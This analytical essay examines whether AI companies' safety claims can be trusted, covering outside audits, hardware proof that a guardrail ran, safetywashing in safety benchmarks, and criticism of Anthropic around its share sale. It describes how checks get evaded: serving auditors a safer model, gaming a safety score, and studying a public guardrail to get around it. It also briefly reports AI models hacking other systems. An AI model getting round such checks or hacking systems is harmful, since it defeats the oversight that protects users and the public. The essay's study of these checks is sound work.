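Outsiders may learn more by paying less attention to promises. In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) points out that the people who write a company's ethical principles may be sincere, yet the principles can still be useless for predicting what the company will do. The writers do not control the budget or the pressure from competitors. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a promise is sincere by reading it, because they cannot observe intentions.

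Rosenstock therefore thinks that trying to make promises credible may be a mistake, because it sets up a contest in which every company wants the benefits of making a commitment without the burden of keeping it. Rosenstock suggests looking for broader signs that a company deserves trust, including those it gives off in its ordinary business.

Signs that a company takes safety seriously are more useful if they are hard to fake. A safety framework is easier to fake, much as harmless frogs can have bright colours like those that advertise a poisonous frog's poison. Some gazelles jump high when they see a predator, which a slow or weak gazelle would struggle to do. How a company divides its computing power between safety research and new products is similarly harder to fake, because the company cannot use the same computing power for both.

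Outsiders rarely see how a company divides its resources. Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team working on how people could control extremely intelligent AI. When he left in May 2024, he said publicly that it had become clear managers would not give the team the resources they had promised, which is how people outside the company heard about it.

Even a good signal can become less reliable when people are rewarded for it. Rosenstock recalls the story of British officials in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to collect it. If customers reward AI companies for a high score on a safety test, the companies will work on raising the score, whether or not this makes their models safer. Companies can also mislead people without lying, by publishing their good results and leaving out the bad ones. A range of checks is harder to game than a single score.

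### The case for outside audits

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, now argues that outsiders should be able to see what happens inside AI companies. Fortune (2026) summarized his view as being that these companies shouldn't be allowed to "grade their own homework." He co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that launched in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says its purpose is to work out how to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

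The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would cover the whole company, not only its finished models, because a model can cause harm before its release if someone steals it or the company uses it carelessly in its own systems. Auditors would check whether the company's claims about safety and security are true, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would see confidential information about how the company trains its models and makes decisions, and they would interview staff.

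Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much an audit can establish. At the first, auditors spend limited time on a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. At the fourth, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues want the companies closest to the frontier to reach the second level soon, but say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

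In the earlier example, a higher level gives auditors a better chance of catching a careless company. A company willing to deceive its auditors might well pass at the first level, so passing would be better evidence about the system the auditors examined than about the company's honesty.

AI companies already accept some outside evaluation, such as the external testing that Anthropic lists among its practices, but such testing can vary widely. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments relied on publicly available information and products. When companies allowed deeper access, they usually negotiated a separate contract, seldom made its terms public, and could influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors published. The best assessments reached only the first assurance level.

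A company has less reason to accept a stricter audit if customers already believe its safety promises. But business customers and insurers could push AI companies towards audits by requiring them, even if no law does, according to The Decoder, a news site. Some people inside the companies also want more scrutiny. Employees of AI companies who, Brundage said, "know where the bodies are buried" contributed part of the $7.5 million that AVERI raised.

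### Proof that a safeguard ran

Software can provide some checks without an auditor. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses a simple form of false advertising, in which a developer claims to run a guardrail but doesn't. A guardrail is a program that screens what an AI agent says or does. Someone using the agent over the internet normally can't tell whether the guardrail is there.

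The proposed solution uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a computer that lets outsiders verify what code is running inside it. The developer puts a public guardrail in this area and loads the private agent behind it. When the agent responds, the hardware or cloud provider's system signs a record containing digital fingerprints of the guardrail code and the response. Users can compare these with the public code and the response they received, without seeing how the agent works.

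Jin and colleagues tried to cheat their own system by changing the guardrail's code, the signed record or the agent's response. The checks caught every attempt. The system made responses about a third slower on average and needed a computer that cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

But they warn against advertising this as proof of safety. In their tests, one widely used guardrail caught only 54% of the unsafe content. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can also study it and find ways around it. For example, an agent that gives financial news could supply a valid proof with every response and still mislead its users.

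A perfect audit of a weak promise would have the same problem. Auditors can confirm that a company ran the test it promised to run before each release, but the test may be a poor one. Under Spence's condition, the proof also reveals little about a developer's intentions, because honest and malicious developers both pay 19 cents an hour for it.

### Cost, secrets and staged checks

Critics of outside checks can first object to the expense. Brundage and colleagues accept that stricter audits cost more and that automation will remove only some of the cost. A company that has raised billions might be able to afford a $100 million audit, but the same audit could cost a small company more than the resulting trust is worth. If customers then assumed that every company without an audit was careless, they would penalize companies that were just too small to afford one.

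Checks can also expose secrets, some of which protect the public. An auditor with access to a model's inner workings is one more person thieves could target, and a published list of weaknesses could help attackers. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and possible buyers. AI auditors could examine the most sensitive material on the company's premises, give their full report to the board and publish a shorter version.

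This makes audits safer for the company, but it requires the public to trust the auditor. An auditor who depends on the company for fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want new ways of paying for audits, and standard contracts so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

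The most troubling objection is that companies can cheat on a check. Brundage calls this the "Volkswagen problem" in an interview for Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026). Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. An AI company could similarly give auditors a safer model than the one its customers use.

Secure hardware might prevent that trick. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using it to confirm that the model under test is the one in use, without revealing the model to the testers. They were writing about agreements between countries, but the method could also work for companies. But they warn that the science of testing AI is so young that many important properties of a model may be impossible to verify. Rosenstock doubts that policing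 can ever be enough, because companies will keep finding loopholes. Rosenstock would rather give them incentives to behave well.

It is harder for a company to stage what its employees say than to stage a test, at least if employees feel free to talk. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking many kinds of claims. But until 2024, OpenAI told departing employees in their exit agreements that they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that the clause should not have been there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his shares to avoid signing. This was also a costly signal, because someone with nothing critical to say would have had little reason to do it.

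## The view that safety branding misleads

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They wrote that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first." They also accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while it weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suited it.

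The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the Statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, remarked that the signatories rarely agree on anything about AI. They include Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. Other signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, where developers share AI models.

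The many names from opposing camps show that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but they are weaker evidence of what the company has done. None of the people named on the Statement's website lists a past or present job at Anthropic, and several run AI companies of their own.

The signatories know that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. They singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and, they think, turns that reputation into commercial and political power.

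### How sincere people could do harm

In *Anthropic delenda est*, Elmore responds to people who ask why anyone would attack Anthropic when there are worse AI companies. Elmore argues that Anthropic does the same harm as the others by trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In Elmore's view, it also does a harm of its own by popularising the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it, which nobody knows to be true.

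On this view, safety branding can mislead even if no one at Anthropic lies. A researcher who fears AI might turn down a job at an ordinary AI company but accept one at Anthropic. An investor with similar worries might buy its shares, and a politician might take its advice. Anthropic then builds better models sooner, and its rivals hurry to catch up. Sincere staff are probably better at recruiting people like themselves, which could make the problem worse.

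In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses Anthropic's leaders of wearing "two faces." Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, should be pursued "very carefully, if at all." A month later, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code, and that the company might soon reach the point at which its policy counts AI as dramatically speeding up progress. The institute also cites a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, as evidence that Anthropic's work on self-improvement had made AI development nearly twice as fast.

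Tegmark contrasts what Anthropic says in public with what it does in private, but most of the institute's examples come from documents Anthropic published. The main exception is a leaked 2023 presentation that offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching." The examples are therefore better evidence that Anthropic is doing something it calls dangerous than that it has hidden the fact.

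Anthropic has long replied that the most serious safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, so people who care about safety need such models to study. In September 2026 it also claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry," according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, and said it had always been open about the risks. Its larger defence is the "race to the top," the idea that its success pushes rivals to be safer. The critics think its success speeds rivals up without making them safer. It could easily make them both faster and safer, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

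The strength of the critics' case depends largely on where the people and money would have gone otherwise. Suppose a safety reputation brings a company 500 researchers. If 450 of them would have joined a rival, the reputation has added only 50 people to the race and moved the rest to an employer that may be more careful. If 300 would have stayed in universities or gone into government, the critics have a much better case.

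Some people who used to trust Anthropic have already stopped. "Anthropic is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan. He said many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed."

### The history of safetywashing

Critics often call this kind of branding safetywashing. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, by analogy with greenwashing. The oil company Chevron, for example, reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve it owns in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected AI companies to start doing something similar as more money and attention went into safety. Scholl's example was a new company that was training AI to operate other software and called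 this the "safest path to general intelligence."

Scholl did not think greenwashing is always dishonest or useless. Hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good, and some of the people who put them up surely care. A reader commented on *Safetywashing* that people in AI ethics had been using the word since at least 2018.

The analogy with greenwashing is imperfect because outsiders can measure how much carbon an oil company emits, while experts still disagree about what makes AI safe. Without an agreed measure of safety, people can use "safetywashing" as an insult for any safety research they think is a waste of time.

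*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) used the word in a narrower, testable sense, to mean presenting an improvement in a model's general ability as an improvement in its safety. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author, runs CAIS and helped to organise the Statement two years later.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and combined them into one ability score for each model. This score is the weighted mix of tests on which the models differed most, and it accounts for about 71% of the variation in the results. They then compared the models' ranking by ability with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

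| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

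For comparison, the tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench correlate with general ability about as closely as an ordinary ability test does. A company could raise these scores by training a bigger model, then announce progress on safety without having done any safety work.

Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had reported results from one half of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a measure of safety. That half contains questions whose answers are in the text. BBQ's creators included it to check reading comprehension, and scores on it have a 77% correlation with models' ability.

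A close correlation doesn't make a quality worthless. A hospital is better off with a model that repeats fewer misconceptions, whatever caused the improvement. But the hospital can't take the improvement as evidence that the developer is unusually careful, because a careless developer with more computing power would get the same improvement.

### What newer tests have changed

More recent results are mixed. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 newer models through four safety tests for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and picks out the unsafe ones. R-Judge's usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether a safety test measures ability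 can therefore depend on how the answers are scored.

The usual R-Judge score is also easy to game. A program that answered "unsafe" every time, without reading the records, would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

Different tests also favoured different models. Of the 18 models that completed three of the tests, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B did the least harm when asked to carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records, the worst result. OpenAI's o3-mini was best at recognising harmless records, and its GPT-4.1-nano was best at resisting hidden malicious instructions. A company could truthfully market any of these three models as the safest by citing only the test on which that model did best. Llama's good result may not reflect caution, because the test measures how much of a harmful task a model completes, so a model that tries and fails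 looks safe.

Better tests would only partly solve this. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only dangers that the designers had defined in advance. Only 36 of the 210 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A model can pass hundreds of these tests and still fail in a way nobody thought to test, and the signatories of the Statement fear this kind of failure most.

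### Governance that outsiders cannot rely on

Critics in the AI safety community also doubt that Anthropic's governance would hold under pressure. The Long-Term Benefit Trust doesn't make the daily decisions about how much testing is enough, and managers know far more about the company than trustees do. A company that will need more money has reason to please investors even before they demand anything. These critics want Anthropic to say what evidence would convince its leaders that powerful AI is too hard to control, and what they would do then.

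Going public may have added to the pressure. Nolan reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading but had fallen towards $1 trillion nine days later. Shareholders who have lost that much are unlikely to welcome a long delay for safety tests.

Anthropic can answer that its trustees have no financial stake, which is more protection than most companies offer. It told City AM that its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards. Critics also rarely say whom they are comparing Anthropic with, and a company might be more trustworthy than its rivals but still not trustworthy enough to build something that could kill everyone.

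But OpenAI's directors also had strong formal powers, and lost when they used them. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether its trustees would do better in a similar dispute.

### Claims that nobody outside could check

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the way Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), the model could find tens of thousands of software flaws, while Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. In tests, Mythos reproduced known flaws and wrote working attacks on them at the first attempt 83.1% of the time.

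Khlaaf pointed out that Anthropic had neither compared the model with existing automated security tools nor given its rate of false alarms. Both are needed to judge how useful the model is. A tool that reports 1,000 flaws is far less useful if only ten of them are real than if 900 are. In comments to a newspaper that the AI Now Institute reproduced, she said withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image, because the company could present the decision as a public service even though it also kept independent experts from checking the claims.

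Anthropic's defence is that a model able to write attacks would be dangerous in the wrong hands. If its claims were true, that was a good reason to keep the model from the public, but not from a few independent testers working under secure conditions, which is the sort of limited access Khlaaf had in mind. Anthropic chose the organisations that did get access, and they were there to fix their own software.

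Anthropic did publish a good deal about the model. The system card that Anthropic (2026) released with it included findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, and Anthropic corrected its account of them the next day. But Eleos studies whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, so its work could not settle how well the model hacks. In a separate risk report, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It called the overall risk very low but conceded that the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

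A company that only cared about its image would probably have left those errors out. Mowshowitz (2026) had been sceptical of such reports but came round in *Anthropic Risk Report* after reading the one from August 2026, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it could have kept to itself. The praise was conditional on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it," which readers of the report cannot check.

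### Warnings that serve the company

The signatories also accused Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation." Safety campaigners say it has tried to weaken laws. The Future of Life Institute complains that Anthropic would not back a major California safety bill in 2024 until legislators had removed key provisions, and that the company's draft federal bill would undermine state laws. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, thinks all the big AI companies are doing this. She said the public is too worried for them to oppose every rule, so their next best move is "to place yourself in the driver's seat."

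People who want less regulation can make nearly the opposite charge, that a company's safety warnings are a way to get laws that keep competitors out. If the company frightens legislators into requiring expensive safety tests, a rich company can pay for them, but a small competitor may not be able to.

Anthropic can point to its endorsement of SB 53, a California law that applies to Anthropic as well as its rivals. But a sincere warning can still be profitable, and a law that helps Anthropic might also protect the public. The best way to judge the charge that safety branding misleads is to examine who would bear the costs of each bill and what the bill would prevent, which doesn't require knowing Anthropic's motives.

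### What the critics want

The critics' demands are hard to reconcile. Elmore objects to anyone building superintelligence without public consent and scientific agreement that it is safe. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants Anthropic to stop work on self-improving AI and push for a law that would make its competitors stop too. Verdon's movement wants AI development to speed up.

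Khlaaf wants Anthropic to focus more on harm that AI is already doing. Cybersecurity researchers cited by the AI Now Institute say criminals have used Claude to commit fraud and to try to write malicious software and steal data from the Mexican government. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Khlaaf said the company was shedding a "veneer of safety" that no longer suited its interests.

No decision about Mythos Preview would have satisfied them all. If Anthropic had released it, Khlaaf could have tested the company's claims, but safety campaigners would have called the release reckless. If Anthropic had never built it, Verdon's followers would have been dismayed. Hendrycks said the signatories share a fear of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good." They don't want Anthropic to make these decisions alone, but they haven't agreed on who should make them.

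### If Anthropic had kept every promise

A perfect record of keeping its pledges would answer some of the company's critics. The complaint about weakened pledges would disappear, and the charge that it is racing would be much less convincing, because a pause commitment still in effect would set a point at which it had to stop. Adler and others who have broken with the company might trust it more.

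The doubts about governance would shrink but not go away. A record of kept promises is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what the company would do if keeping a promise required a far greater sacrifice than any it had made before. The argument over regulation would hardly change, since it depends on what Anthropic asks legislators to do.

Khlaaf's complaint about Mythos Preview was that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claims, and it doesn't depend on Anthropic having broken a promise. Anthropic was arguably doing what a careful company should by holding the model back. It could have answered the complaint by giving independent testers access.

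Elmore's objection might become stronger if Anthropic behaved better, because more people would believe that superintelligence is safe in its hands and more of them would help to build it. Anthropic could satisfy Elmore only by giving up its attempt to build superintelligence.

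## Do customers, staff, investors and the public reward it?

Anthropic and its critics both assume that people reward a reputation for safety. Daniela Amodei thinks it attracts customers, and Elmore fears it attracts recruits. If nobody rewarded it, Anthropic would lose little by being careless, and its critics would have less reason to worry about its branding.

The evidence of a reward is much clearer for consumers and staff than for businesses and investors. Consumers moved to Anthropic in large numbers over a few days in early 2026, and researchers have joined the company because of its reputation for safety. Businesses and investors were also paying for good models and fast growth, so it is hard to tell how much they paid for safety.

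### A weekend in the App Store

Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on Saturday 28 February 2026. Anthropic had just refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of its models, and OpenAI had accepted a Pentagon deal. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, published figures from Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use. American downloads of Claude roughly doubled in two days, rising 37% on the Friday and another 51% on the Saturday. On Monday 2 March, Claude had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

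People seem to have rewarded Anthropic first and punished OpenAI afterwards. On the Friday, when the news was mostly about Anthropic's refusal, ChatGPT's downloads also rose, by 14%. They fell 13% on the Saturday, after OpenAI announced its deal, and nearly four times as many Americans uninstalled ChatGPT as on the day before. Downloads of Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, rose 9%, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%. Some people may have been looking for any alternative to ChatGPT, but Claude gained far more than Gemini.

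Some of Claude's new users were willing to pay. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28% on the Friday and 25% on the Saturday. These purchases are better evidence of commitment than the 5,000 one-star reviews ChatGPT received on 2 March, since posting a review is free.

The episode mattered more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so the 10% rise in Claude's daily users on 2 March equalled less than 0.2% of ChatGPT's. The ChatGPT app's daily US users were down only about 2% on the previous week, although visits to its website that Sunday were down 17%.

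Lee's figures end on 3 March. By then Claude had been in first place for four days, and people were still uninstalling ChatGPT at about three times the previous month's rate. Nobody could know yet how many of the new users would stay. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* called the long-term effect on Anthropic's business unclear.

Claude was also becoming more popular before the dispute. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January. According to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), it rose from 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements to the top ten after them, and stayed there. Lee places it more than 20 places below the top on 22 February, so the two may have used different lists. The advertisements mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT, which has little to do with safety. Anthropic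 had also released several popular products. The same news might have had the same effect on Google's app store, but Claude had reached only fifth place there by 2 March.

Politics may explain some of the switching too. President Trump had called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company," and Axios found people justifying the boycott by citing a $25 million donation from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump group. Someone who disliked Trump could have deleted ChatGPT without having an opinion on AI safety.

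The people who switched probably weren't comparing the companies' written commitments. Altman said that OpenAI's contract contained the same main limits Anthropic had demanded, on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Claude's downloads soared even though Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment that same month. Most of the new users had probably never heard of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they could easily understand a company refusing a powerful customer and losing a contract over it.

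That refusal was a costly signal, and consumers rewarded it quickly. But it concerned what the military may do with a model and revealed little about how carefully Anthropic tests its models or guards their weights. The episode gives a company that wants to please consumers a reason to take dramatic public stands, but no new reason to spend money on testing.

### What businesses are paying for

Anthropic presents safety as part of what it sells. It told investors on the cover of its prospectus that it had chosen to be a public benefit corporation to fit its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility."

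The filing claims that the company's safety positioning attracts customers, but it also describes how the company could lose them. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks. According to Nolan, it warns that the dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra protections in their contracts. Nolan also lists Dario Amodei's personal reputation among the five risks that stood out. The filing also warns that a catastrophe caused by AI might cost more than any one insurer could cover, and possibly more than the whole insurance industry could.

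These passages show that Anthropic's managers think reputation can affect sales, but not how large they think the effect is. Companies going public list almost every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue. Mowshowitz described such filings as mostly repetitive boilerplate, though he thought the important parts deserve attention.

Judging by sales, the quality of a company's models seems to matter more than its reputation for safety. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz called this poor growth by Anthropic's standards and thought the company had struggled relative to OpenAI. He put this down mainly to the models, as people had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Customers also had concerns about how Anthropic keeps data from its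 Fable model, and some observers thought that business is always slower in summer.

Anthropic was still the company best known for safety during those months. If Mowshowitz is right, its reputation did not stop customers from spending more on another company's model when they preferred it. This is one commentator's reading of a single quarter, and safety may have played some part in customers' choices. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had recently hacked other systems, so customers who worried about safety had reasons to be wary of both.

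Developers who can easily switch between models don't seem to put safety branding first either. Axios cited February usage figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. The most used model came from MiniMax, a Chinese company, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth. Price and performance probably explain this ranking better than safety does, although OpenRouter's users may not be typical of business customers. A hospital or bank would find it harder to switch and might care more about its supplier's reputation.

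All these comparisons, like Kahn's in 2025, are limited because Anthropic's models differ from its rivals' in many ways besides safety. A fairer test would offer people the same product with and without evidence that it is safe.

### An experiment with certificates

*Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this kind. In it, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited €100,000 and chose how much of it to let an online bank's adviser invest. Most were offered a robo-adviser, a program that invests money for customers, and the rest were offered a certified human adviser. Of those offered the robo-adviser, one group was told nothing about its quality, another that TÜV, a German organisation well known for checking cars, had certified it, and a third that a mathematical proof showed it would follow customers' preferences about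 risk.

| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Program with certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Program with proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The certificate and the proof had no significant effect on how much people trusted the program or how much money they gave it, and the differences between the three programs could easily be due to chance. The median investment was €15,000 higher with the proof, but people chose widely varying amounts and favoured round numbers like €50,000 and €80,000, so a few different choices could move the median a long way.

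Tausch and colleagues then told half the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Those with gains rated their adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 on average, and those with losses rated it at 3.42. The effect was large even though the researchers had also told everyone that the state of the market was partly responsible.

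If customers judge AI companies by results in the same way, they will reward reliability but not protection against a rare catastrophe.

The experiment may understate what a certificate is worth. The money was imaginary, and people might look harder for evidence of quality when their own savings are at stake. The description of the certified program also said that certification did not ensure that it worked correctly, which can't have made the certificate more persuasive. Tausch and colleagues think professional buyers, such as those who buy software for banks, may take more notice of a certificate because they understand better what has been checked.

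Earlier research on labels, which Tausch and colleagues review, is mixed. Some studies found that seals of approval made shoppers trust websites more, while others, including one on AI certificates, found no effect. One explanation is that a seal helps only a seller that people don't yet trust much. If so, a certificate would help an unknown AI company more than it would help Google or Anthropic.

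People can also misunderstand what a seal means. A 1999 study found that shoppers who saw a seal about a website's business and security practices expected better products. Similarly, a business might take Anthropic's reputation for preventing catastrophes as a sign that Claude makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic would then earn a reputation premium from a customer who was paying for reliability.

A survey in which businesses say they value safety would be weak evidence that they pay for it. In surveys that Tausch and colleagues cite, about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important to them when choosing a financial adviser. But in their experiment, people offered a certified program invested about as much as people who knew nothing about the program's quality.

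### Recruits and resignations

Anthropic's reputation has helped it recruit. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, drawn by the company's founding mission. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks AI among the most neglected dangers to humanity.

People from that world were still joining years later. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced a move to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, and had led a team there that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be.

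Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained new models, left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026. He said he chose Anthropic because it is known for its work on safety, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima. His move fits Anthropic's defence that it draws researchers away from rivals who may be less careful. Carlsmith's move fits the critics' fear that safety branding brings new people into the AI race, although his work on Claude's character may also make Claude safer. Two cases can't show which kind of recruit is more common.

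Coxon resigned in September, after four months. He told *Scoop* that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested (Mills, 2026). His resignation post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Giving up the shares was a costly signal, as it had been when Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his at OpenAI. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but he was warning about every company in the race, so it is hard to see how he could have profited.

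He thought Anthropic's safety efforts were earnest. He did not accuse it of breaking its promises and said he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what would come next. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills. He had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks unless governments stepped in or the whole industry slowed down.

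Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety, found it largely deserved, and left anyway. His departure complicates the bond model, in which employees punish a company for being careless. To keep him, Anthropic would have had to leave the AI race or persuade its rivals to slow down; honouring its existing commitments more strictly would not have been enough.

A reputation for safety also attracts the people who are most likely to object in public. Fortune (2026) reported that two current employees backed some of what Coxon said, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research. Such employees make outsiders more likely to learn of a breach, which strengthens the bond. They also make the company's reputation more fragile, because journalists pay more attention when a researcher leaves a company known for caution.

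Before 2026, several researchers had left OpenAI with public warnings, while Anthropic had largely avoided such resignations. The contrast is some evidence that a safety reputation helps a company keep its staff, especially since OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged criticism until 2024. But public resignations are a poor measure of how content other employees are, because people can leave quietly or stay for the money.

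NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each, although early employees presumably hold far more than recent recruits. The researchers who turned down Meta's offers in 2025 may have believed in Anthropic's mission, but they may also have guessed that its shares would be worth more than what Meta offered.

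Anthropic employees' reasons for staying may become clearer once they have sold their shares. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. Someone who is already rich is less likely to stay for the salary, but could stay out of ambition or interest in the work as well as belief in the company's safety mission.

### What the share sale can and cannot show

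Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the public sale and another $26 billion from a private one. It had stressed responsible development to prospective investors, and Dario Amodei said before ringing the opening bell that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been there from the start.

The company's safety commitments evidently did not put investors off. Amodei promised that day to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe, whatever the business pressure. People who bought shares accepted the risk that he would keep that promise. They may also have expected it to cost them nothing, because they assumed he would never have to delay a model for long.

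Anthropic's share price moved too much to show how much investors valued safety. The company sold the shares at $83. Tangermann's *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (2026) reports that they opened above $111 and fell to about $97 within minutes. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports that they dropped as low as $73.85 the following week, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, their highest close up to then. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026) reports that they rose almost 11% on Friday 4 December to close at $91.88. They must therefore have closed just below $83 on Thursday, down more than a fifth in three days.

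Estimates of the company's total value are even less helpful. Tangermann put it at over $1.3 trillion on the first day, while Nolan put it at about $1.76 trillion at that day's close. The price did not close above $100 until 30 November, so they probably counted the shares differently. The later fall Nolan reported therefore probably overstates shareholders' losses.

Many other things affected the price. Nvidia's chief executive had resigned the week before the sale in a scandal that dampened enthusiasm for AI shares. Investors worried about how much companies were borrowing and spending on data centres, and politicians who had campaigned against data centres were about to take control of Congress. Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic made money. Tangermann called it nowhere near profitable, while Mowshowitz said it was profitable and that its huge reported loss came from an accounting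 rule that made some of its debts grow as its shares rose in value.

To isolate the value of safety, an analyst would need news that changed only investors' view of how careful Anthropic is. The analyst could then compare that day's change in the share price with the change at similar companies. This was hardly possible by early December, because Anthropic's shares had traded for less than three weeks and OpenAI, the obvious comparison, had postponed its own share sale. *The MisAnthropic Statement* came out the day before trading began, so there was no earlier market price to measure its effect against.

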